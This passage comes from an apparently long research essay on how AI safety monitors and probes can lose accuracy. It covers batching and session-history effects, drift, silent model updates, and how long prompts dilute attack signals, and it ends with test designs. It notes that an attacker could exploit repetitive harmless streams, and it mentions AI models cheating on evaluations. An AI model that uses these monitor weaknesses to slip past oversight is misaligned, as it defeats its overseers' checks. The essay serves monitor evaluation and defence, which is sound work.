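With D at 1%, this is 4.5% of decisions, and with D at 10% it is 14.4%. A monitor flags far fewer than half of all items, so fewer of its decisions change overall, but the flags themselves become less stable. With D at 10%, Xie and Alanwar's more general formula gives:

| Share of items flagged | Decisions that differ between two batches | Flags that disappear in a new batch |
|---|---|---|
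| 50% | 14.4% | 14% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 46% |

In the last row, a new batch would remove almost half of the flags and flag a similar number of other items. The calculation probably overstates this risk for obvious harm, because it uses a single bell curve, on which most flagged items are only just above the threshold. If harmful items score far higher than everything else, the other items in the batch will rarely change the verdict. In the experiment, the effect also depended on how ambiguous the task was. On reviews, where the models agreed closely with the true ratings, a new batch changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions about whether a review was above the cut-off.

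Batching changed the verdicts on some items consistently, not just at random. When each item was judged in fifteen different batches, the majority verdict still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases.

### Five earlier answers or fifty

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a long run of similar answers matters more than a short one, which random batches can't show. The study made 84,088 calls to 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They saw each of 63 test items either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

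The average shift was about five percentage points. Temkit interprets it as a pull towards the earlier answers and, overall, towards "no". That interpretation conflicts with the paper's own definition of its score, which is the change in the share of answers that match the run. After a history of mostly "no", a negative score therefore means that "no" became less common. The balanced histories also count "no" as the matching answer. By that definition, the results are:

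| Earlier answers | Temkit's score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −11.3 points | +11.3 points |
| Half "no", half "yes" | −10.1 points | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

Other results in the paper support the definition over the interpretation. Temkit lists five borderline comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten on their own but accepted ten times out of ten after a run of mostly "no" answers. In a separate check of two small models, the probability of "yes" rose after both kinds of run. For one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, the average probability of "yes" was only 14% when the code items were presented alone. Its score on those items after 50 balanced answers was −45 points, but "no" could hardly have become that much more common from that starting point.

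On this reading, any history of judgments made the models approve more often, by about nine points on average. (The five-point average is lower because scores with opposite signs partly cancel.) But the models approved about six points less often after a run of approvals than after a run of rejections, so relative to each other, the runs pushed them away from the earlier answers.

Most of the shift seems to come from the earlier judgments rather than from simply having an earlier conversation. When Temkit replaced the 50 balanced judgments with trivia questions, the shift on code items fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama.

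Five earlier answers had the same average effect as fifty. This counts against anything like fatigue, which should affect the fifty-first verdict more than the sixth. Mackworth's participants got worse over half an hour, whereas these models had already changed by the first point Temkit measured, and may have changed after a single answer. Llama was a partial exception in the check of probabilities. Its chance of saying "yes" rose by a further 4 points between 5 and 50 earlier answers when those answers were mostly "no", and by 13 points when they were mostly "yes".

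Temkit also thinks the plateau rules out gradual learning from the history. It is weaker evidence on that point, because the mix of answers was about the same at every length. Suppose a watcher estimates how common "yes" is by a simple rule, (number of "yes" answers + 1) / (number of items + 2):

| Earlier items | Estimate if one in ten was "yes" | Estimate if none was "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 8% |
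| 50 | 12% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

With one "yes" in ten, the watcher's estimate of how common "yes" is barely changes after the first few items, so this watcher would also level off early. In an unbroken run of harmless items, the estimate would keep falling and the watcher's threshold for saying "yes" would keep rising. A watcher who has learned that "yes" is rare should say it less often, but the models in Temkit's results said it more often. That increase is better evidence against this kind of expectancy than the plateau is.

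The shift was also concentrated on uncertain items. The average score was −13.5 points on items where a model's answers had varied most without any history, compared with −4.1 on items where it had always given the same answer. Verdicts on clearly bad items, such as threats and insecure code, hardly changed. Comment moderation, the task closest to a monitor's, had an average score of −3.1 points, with an uncertainty range that just included zero.

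A monitor that is asked "Is this harmful?" will answer "no" many times in a row in ordinary traffic. In Temkit's main experiment, runs of "no" had about 1.5 times as much effect as runs of "yes" on the same items, so such a monitor may be more susceptible. This is an inference, because "no" meant rejecting an item in that experiment, while here it means letting one pass. If models drift towards the word "yes", the monitor will flag more, but if they drift towards approval, it will flag less. Temkit tried to distinguish these two kinds of drift by asking whether code should be rejected, but 21 items and two small models were too few to settle the question.

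The paper's claim that the position of earlier answers doesn't matter has a similar problem. Temkit placed five answers, most of them "no", at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation with 45 balanced answers, and found average shifts of 36 to 39 points for all three placements. But 50 balanced answers alone shifted the same two models by an average of about 38 points, so the balanced answers could account for the whole effect, wherever the other five were.

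### Verdicts that swing away from the last one

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a clearer case of earlier verdicts making the opposite verdict more likely. They asked three models to accept or reject the same 30 research proposals, all in one prompt, and repeated this 200 times in shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

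A small gap of this kind would appear even if the model ignored its earlier verdicts. Once it has accepted a good proposal, the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can explain a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 points. The actual gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9, so the order of the proposals almost certainly mattered.

Li and Ding use a statistical model in which four influences add up to determine the odds that a judge accepts a proposal. These are the proposal's quality, the judge's recent verdicts, whether the proposal is first in its batch, and how strict the judge is in that batch. Because the model includes quality, it separates the effect of order from the effect of having already used up a good proposal. In all three judges, an acceptance reduced the odds of accepting the next proposal.

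Only the last verdict affected Gemini's next one, whereas the last three affected Claude Haiku 4.5's. For Haiku, the fitted values imply that a proposal with a 60% chance of acceptance after three rejections would have about a 21% chance after three acceptances in the same batch. Li and Ding then collected 100 new batches to check the fitted model's predictions. Of 36 figures for how often one kind of verdict followed another, 34 fell inside the predicted ranges.

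The first item can also be a special case. In a simulation that used Claude Haiku's fitted values and six proposals of nearly equal quality, the judge accepted a proposal about 91% of the time when it came first and about 42% of the time when it came second. After that, the rate settled at slightly over half. With Gemini's fitted values, the rate was almost the same in every position. A test that compares the start of a session with the rest could therefore show a sharp decline for one model and none for another, even if neither changes gradually.

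A memory of one to three verdicts is consistent with Temkit's plateau. If only the last three verdicts count, a run of acceptances has no further effect after the third. If passing a harmless item works like accepting a proposal, a monitor that sees mostly harmless items should be slightly more likely to flag the next one. But the judges accepted only 57% to 69% of proposals, so they rarely produced long runs of the same verdict, and the fitted model may not hold for a monitor that has passed a thousand items without a flag.

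### Earlier verdicts and earlier facts

A session history contains both the facts of earlier items and the verdicts on them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. Their models decided requests for refunds and similar claims under written rules. Before each decision, the model saw three past cases with their recorded decisions. The requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. The past cases were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed so that they clearly deserved approval or denial.

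DeepSeek's approval rates for the new request were:

| Recorded decisions on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Recorded approvals raised the model's approval rate by 41.7 points on average. But when no decisions were recorded, past cases that deserved approval lowered the rate by 26.2 points compared with past cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker next to them. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same two effects, at 32.7 and 21.0 points.

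The facts moved the model's verdicts about as much for requests that human annotators would have approved (24.6 points) as for those they would have denied (23.3 points). The effect was therefore more like a shift in the model's threshold than a change in how well it told the two kinds of request apart.

In a normal history, the verdicts match the facts of the past cases, so the two push the next decision in opposite directions. When the past cases were near-copies of the current request, the verdicts had the larger effect. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after correctly approved cases and 28.7% after correctly denied ones. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, the effect of the verdicts shrank to 9.0 points, while the facts still pushed the other way by 22.3 points. Combining these figures gives a net shift of roughly 13 points away from the earlier verdicts.

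Findings that seem to conflict could be reconciled if items that closely resemble earlier ones get the same verdicts, while items that are merely of the same general kind are judged by contrast. Li and Ding's 30 proposals were presumably not near-copies of one another, so this explanation would predict a contrast. Xie and Alanwar also found that both parts of a history matter. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%.

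The most direct test of the explanation was inconclusive. Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek decide three clear cases and then a close one in the same conversation. Its approval rate on the close case was 9.4 percentage points lower after three approvals than after three denials, but the 95% interval ran from 26.8 points lower to 5.4 points higher. The explanation also doesn't account for Temkit's finding that a balanced history, too, made models approve more.

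Nobody has tested this explanation on monitors, but if it is right, the danger depends on how repetitive the stream is. A varied stream of harmless items would make the monitor slightly more likely to flag a borderline one. A stream of almost identical harmless commands could make it approve a harmful variant, and an attacker could create such a stream on purpose. Auto mode's monitor would be less exposed to this because it doesn't receive its own earlier verdicts, although the earlier commands could still affect it through a contrast effect.

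Verdicts on clear cases again shifted less than verdicts on close calls. DeepSeek always denied 44 of the requests when it saw no past cases, and recorded decisions had almost no effect on its verdicts for these, although the past cases here came from other requests.

A monitor that rereads a session as it grows could also see its earlier verdict on it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies a similar situation, in which a judge scores a revised answer after seeing an earlier score for it. Yao and colleagues report that the new score shifts towards the earlier one. A monitor that sees it first judged the session harmless might therefore keep to that verdict.

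### When the target is rare

In most of these experiments, both verdicts were common. Even Temkit's most one-sided histories had one minority answer in ten. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) came closer to a search for rare targets. Two models screened studies for five literature reviews, in which 2.9% to 53% of the candidates were relevant. The models judged the studies either one at a time or in batches of 20.

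People miss more targets when targets are rare, but Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern when it screened studies in batches. In the four reviews where at most 17.4% of studies were relevant, batching raised the share of studies it included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the review where 53% were relevant, batching lowered that share by 25.3 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may have moved towards including a moderate share of each batch, although their experiment could not establish the cause. If so, a monitor that works in batches would flag too many items when targets are rare.

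In one review, only 71 of the 2,048 studies were relevant. Batching gained 29 correct inclusions and lost 13, a net gain of 16 hits, but it also added 72 false alarms. The hit rate rose by about 23 percentage points and the false alarm rate by about 4, as might happen with a looser threshold for inclusion.

GPT-5-mini barely changed in the three reviews with the rarest targets. Xie and Alanwar also cite a 2024 study by Matter and colleagues in which GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches, a shift that would worry a developer. The effect of batching on the threshold therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

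Hida and colleagues also told the models what share of the studies was relevant. A monitor that adjusted its threshold to the base rate should have become much stricter when told that 2.9% were relevant. When given studies in batches, Llama changed none of its 6,642 decisions. GPT-5-mini changed between 0.9% and 9.3%, depending on the review, with no clear improvement. At least in these two models, a stated base rate had little influence on the threshold.

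A batch of 20 is still a very short watch, so the models never had to find one target after hundreds of irrelevant items. With 2.9% of studies relevant, more than half of such batches would contain no relevant study.

Mao tested much rarer events, with tool failures as infrequent as 1 in 10,000. Three small open models repeatedly called a tool that occasionally returned an invalid result. Mao measured how many words the models used to explain a failure and how confident they said they were, but neither measures detection. In one condition, for example, the model had to explain every failure as soon as it happened, so the length of its explanation does not show how well it detects failures. The experiment did not collect the hits and false alarms needed to calculate sensitivity or a threshold.

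Mao also partly staged the rarest failures. Each run had at most 50 trials, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a failure in only about one run in 200, and no run at the three lowest rates produced one. Mao therefore inserted one failure into each run, after a block of ready-made success messages and a note describing a long streak of successes. The models had read about thousands of successful trials without working through them.

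When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28.4 words, for failures that occurred once in 20 trials. At the three lowest failure rates, they averaged 17 to 19 words. However, these differences were not statistically significant.

Mao came closer to testing detection in the runs with inserted failures, by checking whether the models called the failure unusual. When Qwen3 8B had not been told about the failure, it described the invalid result correctly in two of three cases but still concluded that nothing unusual had happened. A monitor that did this would miss the harm despite having read the evidence. But there were only three cases per model, and none with common failures for comparison, so the error may have had nothing to do with rarity.

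Mao's study also provides weak evidence of gradual change. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes reported its confidence without being asked. In some sessions the figure fell step by step from 100 to 0 over the trials, while in others it stayed at 100. The decline did not appear in the runs with ready-made success messages, and Mao suggests that the model may have been continuing a pattern in its own earlier text. The decline is a reason not to assume that every effect of a session history levels off after five items, although lower reported confidence need not mean that the model detects less.

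Nobody appears to have published a test that closely matches a human watch, in which one monitor judges thousands of items in a single conversation, with harmful items as rare as they are in practice, and researchers track how its hits and false alarms change along the way. Such a test would need a lot of material. If each item takes 200 tokens, a context of a million tokens holds about 5,000 of them. Only about five would be harmful at a base rate of 0.1%, the example that *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses for a rare violation. The items would also fill the context, so a fall in hits could come from the amount of text, as in Martin and Roger's padded transcripts, rather than from the run of harmless verdicts.

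## Do monitors fall behind as traffic changes?

A fixed monitor can still get worse as the users, tasks and AI models it watches change. When researchers freeze a classifier and test it over months or years, its performance usually falls, though how quickly depends heavily on the task. Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of monitor, such as fraud and malware detectors, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a monitor of AI agents. A hosted monitor can also change suddenly when the provider updates its underlying model, even if the traffic stays the same.

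Suppose developers tune an AI agent's monitor in spring on sessions from English-speaking programmers and then don't update it. By winter, accountants may be using the agent for spreadsheets, customers in Brazil may be writing to it in Portuguese, and the company may have replaced the agent's model with one that writes longer commands.

### What each kind of change does

The inputs can change while the definition of harm stays the same, as in that example. The definition of harm can also change, for instance when a company forbids its agents to use an outside service it used to allow. This is concept drift, which *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines as a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the thing to predict. Harm can also become rarer or more common, which is a change in the base rate.

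These changes affect a monitor's record differently. Suppose that a monitor reads a million items, 1,000 of them harmful, and has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Each later row of the table changes one thing:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |
| A fifth of all items come from an unfamiliar tool | 82% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
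| A new rule makes 500 more items harmful | 60% | 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 100 items are harmful | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

The second row assumes that the monitor catches half of the harmful items from the new tool and flags 5% of the harmless ones. The third assumes that the monitor flags 1% of the newly forbidden items, as it did when they were allowed.

After the new rule takes effect, the monitor returns the same verdicts as before. Its hit rate falls because 495 correct passes now count as misses. A rule that permits something previously forbidden would instead turn hits into false alarms.

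People tend to raise their threshold for flagging an item when targets become rare. A fixed monitor that judges each item separately does not, so its error rates stay the same, but almost all of its flags are then false alarms. Its human reviewers therefore have a much rarer target to find.

### Probes trained on short inputs

Kramár and colleagues measured how unfamiliar inputs affected their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few conversations, and set the thresholds using only short prompts. They tested the probes on very long prompts, made by surrounding a short request with code from public software projects. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another test used conversations in which an attack became apparent only over several turns.

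The designs differ in how they combine the scores of individual tokens:

| Probe | Misses, short | Misses, long | Misses, multi-turn | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Same training, but maximum used in the test | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
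| Maximum over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The false alarms here are on ordinary traffic. Harmless questions about security, such as how a past data breach happened, were harder to classify correctly. The windowed probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones and 11.5% of the multi-turn ones.

Averaging fails on long inputs because a short harmful request has almost no effect on the average. If 20 tokens reveal an attack, they are 2% of a 1,000-token prompt but 0.02% of a 100,000-token one. Suppose that each of them scores +60, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above zero. The probe flags the short prompt, which averages +0.22, but misses the long one, which averages −0.99. Those 20 tokens would have to score about 5,000 each to bring the long prompt's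 average up to zero. By the usual formula, the averaging probe's d′ fell from roughly 3.4 on short inputs to 0.2 on long ones, so lowering the threshold would have caught few more attacks for the number of false alarms it added.

An attention probe learns to give more weight to tokens that matter, which delays the problem. If each of the 20 tokens has an attention score 5 points higher than every other token, together they get 75% of the weight in 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in 900,000. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag long inputs too often, but in their published results the plain attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 87.9% of the attacks. It also flagged none of the harmless long prompts when they chose the thresholds by a different rule.

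The many false alarms came from probes that score a prompt by its highest token score. Adding harmless text cannot lower that score, but each extra token is another chance for it to be high by accident. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One version of the probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

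As a compromise, the probe averages the scores within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. Text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage, and in a plain average, a single stray token counts for only a tenth of its window. Kramár and colleagues' version also weights the tokens within each window by attention. It missed 3% of the long attacks, although its training data included no long prompts.

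Training on long inputs also solved the problem, cutting the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%. This is what one would expect if the misses came from poor fit rather than a fixed limit on what a probe can extract from long text. However, training cost 22 times as much because the internal activity for prompts of up to a million tokens exceeded the chips' memory.

Neither remedy helped much with multi-turn attacks, and the training set contained only 41 of these. The windowed probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks. The probe that missed only 2.7% also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A developer who has adapted a monitor to one kind of shift in traffic therefore can't assume that it will handle another.

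Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, which passes only the probe's uncertain cases to a prompted language model. Their best version sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But a cascade doesn't help if a long prompt dilutes an attack so much that the probe gives it a confidently low score, because the case is then never passed to the language model.

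### How fast frozen classifiers decline

Kramár and colleagues changed the inputs all at once. In deployment, inputs usually change gradually, and a few studies have measured the decline in monitor performance over time.

The steepest decline is in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), where a classifier predicted which questions on the Stack Exchange forums would attract engagement. Over 52 weeks without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Random guessing gives 0.5, so some of the cues it had learned had probably come to predict the opposite outcome. Each quarterly retraining produced a clear jump in performance.

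Fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) got worse over four successive periods. A detector that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20 on F1, a score that combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. The sharpest drop coincided with a fall in the fraud rate from 3.49% to 3.13%, but that change is too small to explain much. If the hit rate and the share of correct flags were both 27%, the lower fraud rate would reduce F1 only to about 0.26. Retraining helped but didn't stop the decline.

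Malware detectors have the longest record, and it shows uneven decline. A model in *MADCAT* (2025), trained on data from 2012 to 2014, declined gradually from 2015 to 2018. *ADAPT* (2025) found a marked decline on Android malware but little on BODMAS, another malware dataset. In *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android apps, F1 fell over the years but partly recovered after 2018, perhaps because the data from 2019 to 2022 was more like the training data. A single before-and-after comparison could therefore exaggerate the decline or miss it.

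The type of error varies too. In *LAMDA*'s own tests, the detectors mainly missed more malware over time, while false alarms stayed low and stable, probably because harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. *CITADEL* (2025) describes another detector that, on the same data, increasingly labelled harmless apps as malware after 2017 but missed almost no malicious ones. That detector received regular updates, so updating a monitor doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate.

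The closest case to an AI monitor is in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). At a strict false alarm setting, a misuse detector trained only on the first month's prompts had a hit rate of 95.8%, compared with 99.7% for one retrained weekly.

Prompted language models may decline more slowly than these classifiers. *Drift Happens* (2026) found that models that kept a general pretrained component fixed during task training performed more steadily over time than models that closely fitted their training period. The model that scored best initially was often the least robust later. A prompted monitor relies on broad pretraining rather than a narrow set of examples, so it may have some of the same protection, but this is an extrapolation from image and text classifiers.

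### Updates behind an unchanged name

Many developers run their monitor on a model that another company hosts, and select it by name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways the service can change under that name. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, as with the infrastructure bugs that affected Claude in 2025. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. The response to a request doesn't indicate that either change has happened.

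Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reviewed nine providers and found that only two publish a list of which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months, though it documented them. All nine also offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but a developer can't always tell whether a name is fixed. Temkit warns that the names of Claude 4.6 models might later point to an updated model, but Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic documents these names as permanent.

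The same issue arises with services built for monitoring. In *Moderation Model Changed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a notice that the company would automatically update "text-moderation-latest" the next day. Users could avoid the change by switching to a "stable" version. OpenAI's current guide describes "omni-moderation-latest". *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) followed OpenAI's moderation service and several chat models through summer 2025 and found signs of unannounced changes as well as the announced ones.

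Unannounced changes seem to be fairly common, at least among smaller hosts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.9 per model per year (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, and none affected the 19 OpenAI models in the sample. No provider confirmed a specific change, and some of the changes may have involved only software or hardware.

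Verdicts can change substantially when a model is updated. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between versions of one model and 53 between versions of the other, while repeated runs of the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay marking. Severity shifted in all five, and agreement between scores changed in at least four, with no consistent direction. The versions in these studies were openly different, but a monitor that runs under a general model name could switch to a new version without its developer noticing.

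### Probes on an updated model

Updating a model can also make the probes that monitor it less accurate, because probes read the model's internal activity. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes and then altered the models. Compressing a model's weights to save memory reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning (further training) did so in 43% to 54%. New probes trained on the altered models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the relevant information, but in a form the old probes could not read well.

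AUC measures how well a probe ranks cases, and it can stay steady while a fixed threshold becomes badly wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with a successor. In 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUC never moved by more than 0.006. The two most extreme cases both involved the open model Mistral 7B:

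| Update | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 39.6% → 79.1% | 1.0% → 15.1% | 2.1 → 1.8 |
| Chat model 0.1 to 0.2 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 1.0% → 0.06% | 3.0 → 2.9 |

In the second case, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts but could still tell them from harmless ones almost as well as before. The new model gave lower scores to both kinds of prompt, which made the unchanged threshold stricter in effect. A stricter threshold is also the best-supported part of the human decrement, but here the change happened in a single step. Large shifts may be less common in routine updates. Most came from turning a base model into a chat model. In the group that mainly covered later chat versions and training stages, only three of the nine updates changed the false alarm rate by a factor of two. That group also used different prompts and formatting, so the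 kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

Monitors can also lose something they rely on when a new model arrives. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes more than twenty ways this could happen in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning would lose its evidence if future agents reasoned in hidden internal states. AISI adds that some of these losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

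### Whether to call this a vigilance decrement

Drift can lower a monitor's hit rate, but time on watch does not cause it, so neither rest nor a fresh context will help.

Retraining improves a monitor's performance, as the forum classifier's quarterly jumps show most clearly, though the fraud detectors kept declining between updates. If a probe's scores have shifted after a model update, resetting the threshold may be enough. "Drift" is therefore a better name than "vigilance decrement", which would point developers towards the wrong remedy.

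## How to measure decline in a monitor

A developer can test whether a monitor declines by showing it the same case and changing one other thing: the length of the transcript around the case, the series of items the monitor reviews beforehand, or the date of the test. Each change tests a different meaning of "time on task." All three tests need harmless cases as well as harmful ones, and far more harmful cases than ordinary traffic contains.

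### Transcript length

The researcher starts with a harmful action and writes a harmless version that differs only in the detail that makes the action harmful. For example, if the harmful action is an agent uploading a customer file to an address the user never mentioned, in the harmless version the agent uploads the same file to the address the user gave. The researcher puts each version at the same point in the same harmless session, then repeats this at several session lengths and positions.

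Four lengths (10,000, 100,000, 400,000 and 800,000 tokens) and three positions (near the start, in the middle and near the end) make twelve conditions. With 140 pairs in each, the monitor reads 3,360 transcripts, or about 1.1 billion tokens. The longest transcripts account for 61% of that text, but they are where a decline is most likely.

If harmful and harmless conversations aren't matched, a monitor can score well by detecting something other than harm. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe an extreme case in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 chatbot conversations. Every conversation that gradually builds up to harm has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counts messages gets a perfect score. In their own benchmark, Mishra and colleagues matched harmful and harmless conversations by topic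 and number of turns.

### Session history

A researcher can test how earlier items affect a monitor's verdicts by having it judge an item in a fresh context and then again after runs of, say, 5, 50 and 500 others. Borderline items are the most useful, because earlier items barely changed the verdicts on clear cases in experiments so far. The test also needs harmless items, to show whether the monitor has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones or has only shifted its threshold for flagging them.

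A run of 500 items also adds a lot of text. To measure the effect of the text alone, the researcher can do a comparison run of the same length that replaces the judgments with other text, such as the trivia questions Temkit used.

When targets are rare in human studies, each minute of the watch provides little data. Skinner and Giesbrecht acknowledge that the task they recommend has this limitation. Tests of AI monitors can avoid it, because researchers can copy the monitor's context after the 500th item and give each copy a different test item to get hundreds of verdicts from the same point in the watch. They should still use several histories, in case one has an unusual effect.

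### Time in service

To test for decline over months, the developer saves a set of labelled transcripts and has the monitor judge them on a schedule, such as weekly. The transcripts never change, so any lasting change in the results must come from the monitor or the service it runs on. The set can therefore reveal an unannounced model update, but not a change in what users do. To cover such changes, the developer also needs freshly labelled cases from recent traffic and new harmful cases for each new tool or method of attack.

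| Hit rate on the frozen set | Hit rate on new cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of decline |
| Falls | Falls | The model or service has changed |
| Steady | Falls | The traffic has changed |
| Falls | Steady | An update has made the monitor worse on old cases only |

The third row holds only if the new cases represent real traffic. If the team has started writing harder tests, the hit rate on new cases will fall even if nothing has changed in deployment.

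Tracking a monitor's confidence is cheaper than collecting labels, but it can miss a decline in performance. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues slightly altered the numerical representations of text that a safety classifier reads, as an update to the underlying model might. The classifier's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence.

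Harmful cases from real traffic are also hard to find without the monitor's help. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a monitor to detect AI models that cheat on its tests, and estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples people had identified by hand. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* presents the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. The estimated miss rate could be too low, since the cases people notice are probably easier to detect than the ones they overlook.

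### What to report

A useful report gives hits and false alarms separately for each model, length and position, because one average can hide a steep decline. If 90% of the harmful test transcripts are short, a monitor that catches 95% of those but only 60% of the long ones still has an overall hit rate of 91.5%. An average over several models can also mislead, as it did when two of Xu's seven monitors collapsed in long sessions and the other five did not. Accuracy on real traffic is an even worse measure. If one case in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time.

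Refusals and unreadable answers need a separate count because the software around the monitor determines whether they act as flags or passes. Missing results can make the rest hard to use. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that individual airports had not sent complete screening test results to the national database, which limited the use of the data in training.

The hit rate also depends on how many false alarms the company can review. If its staff can review 1,000 per million transcripts, the false alarm rate has to stay at or below 0.1%. The developer can set the threshold to meet that limit on ordinary traffic, then keep it fixed and report the hit rate the company would get in practice at each length. If the monitor gives scores, the developer can also reset the threshold at each length to keep the false alarm rate at 0.1%, so that any remaining fall in the hit rate reflects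 a loss of discrimination.

A set of 140 harmless twins is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because it would usually produce no false alarms. A researcher can estimate the rate from ordinary traffic, since almost all of it is harmless. About ten false alarms in 10,000 ordinary transcripts would put the true rate between roughly 0.05% and 0.18%. For human studies, Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest changing the instructions or rewards so that people raise more false alarms, which makes d′ easier to calculate. A researcher could get more false alarms from a monitor by loosening its threshold or using twins that look more suspicious.

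### How many harmful cases a test needs

To tell a hit rate of p₁ from a hit rate of p₂, a researcher needs approximately this many harmful cases in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. For hit rates of 95% and 85%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 140 cases. Smaller differences require more:

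| Hit rates to tell apart | Harmful cases per condition | Transcripts needed if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 70% | 33 | 3.3 million |
| 95% and 85% | 140 | 14 million |
| 99% and 95% | 280 | 28 million |
| 95% and 90% | 430 | 43 million |

A developer using natural cases would therefore need about 14 million transcripts per condition to detect a fall from 95% to 85%. Someone would also have to find the 140 harmful ones without relying on the monitor under test. Developers have to plant harmful cases instead.

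The formula assumes that each condition uses different actions. If the researcher puts the same actions in short and long transcripts, differences in difficulty between actions cancel out and the test can use fewer actions. About 76 are enough in the best case, where every action the monitor catches in a long transcript is one it also catches in a short transcript.

The actions have to differ from one another. If a researcher puts each of 14 actions in ten sessions, and results for the same action correlate at 0.5, the 140 transcripts carry about as much information as 25 independent cases.

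### Seeded positives at airports

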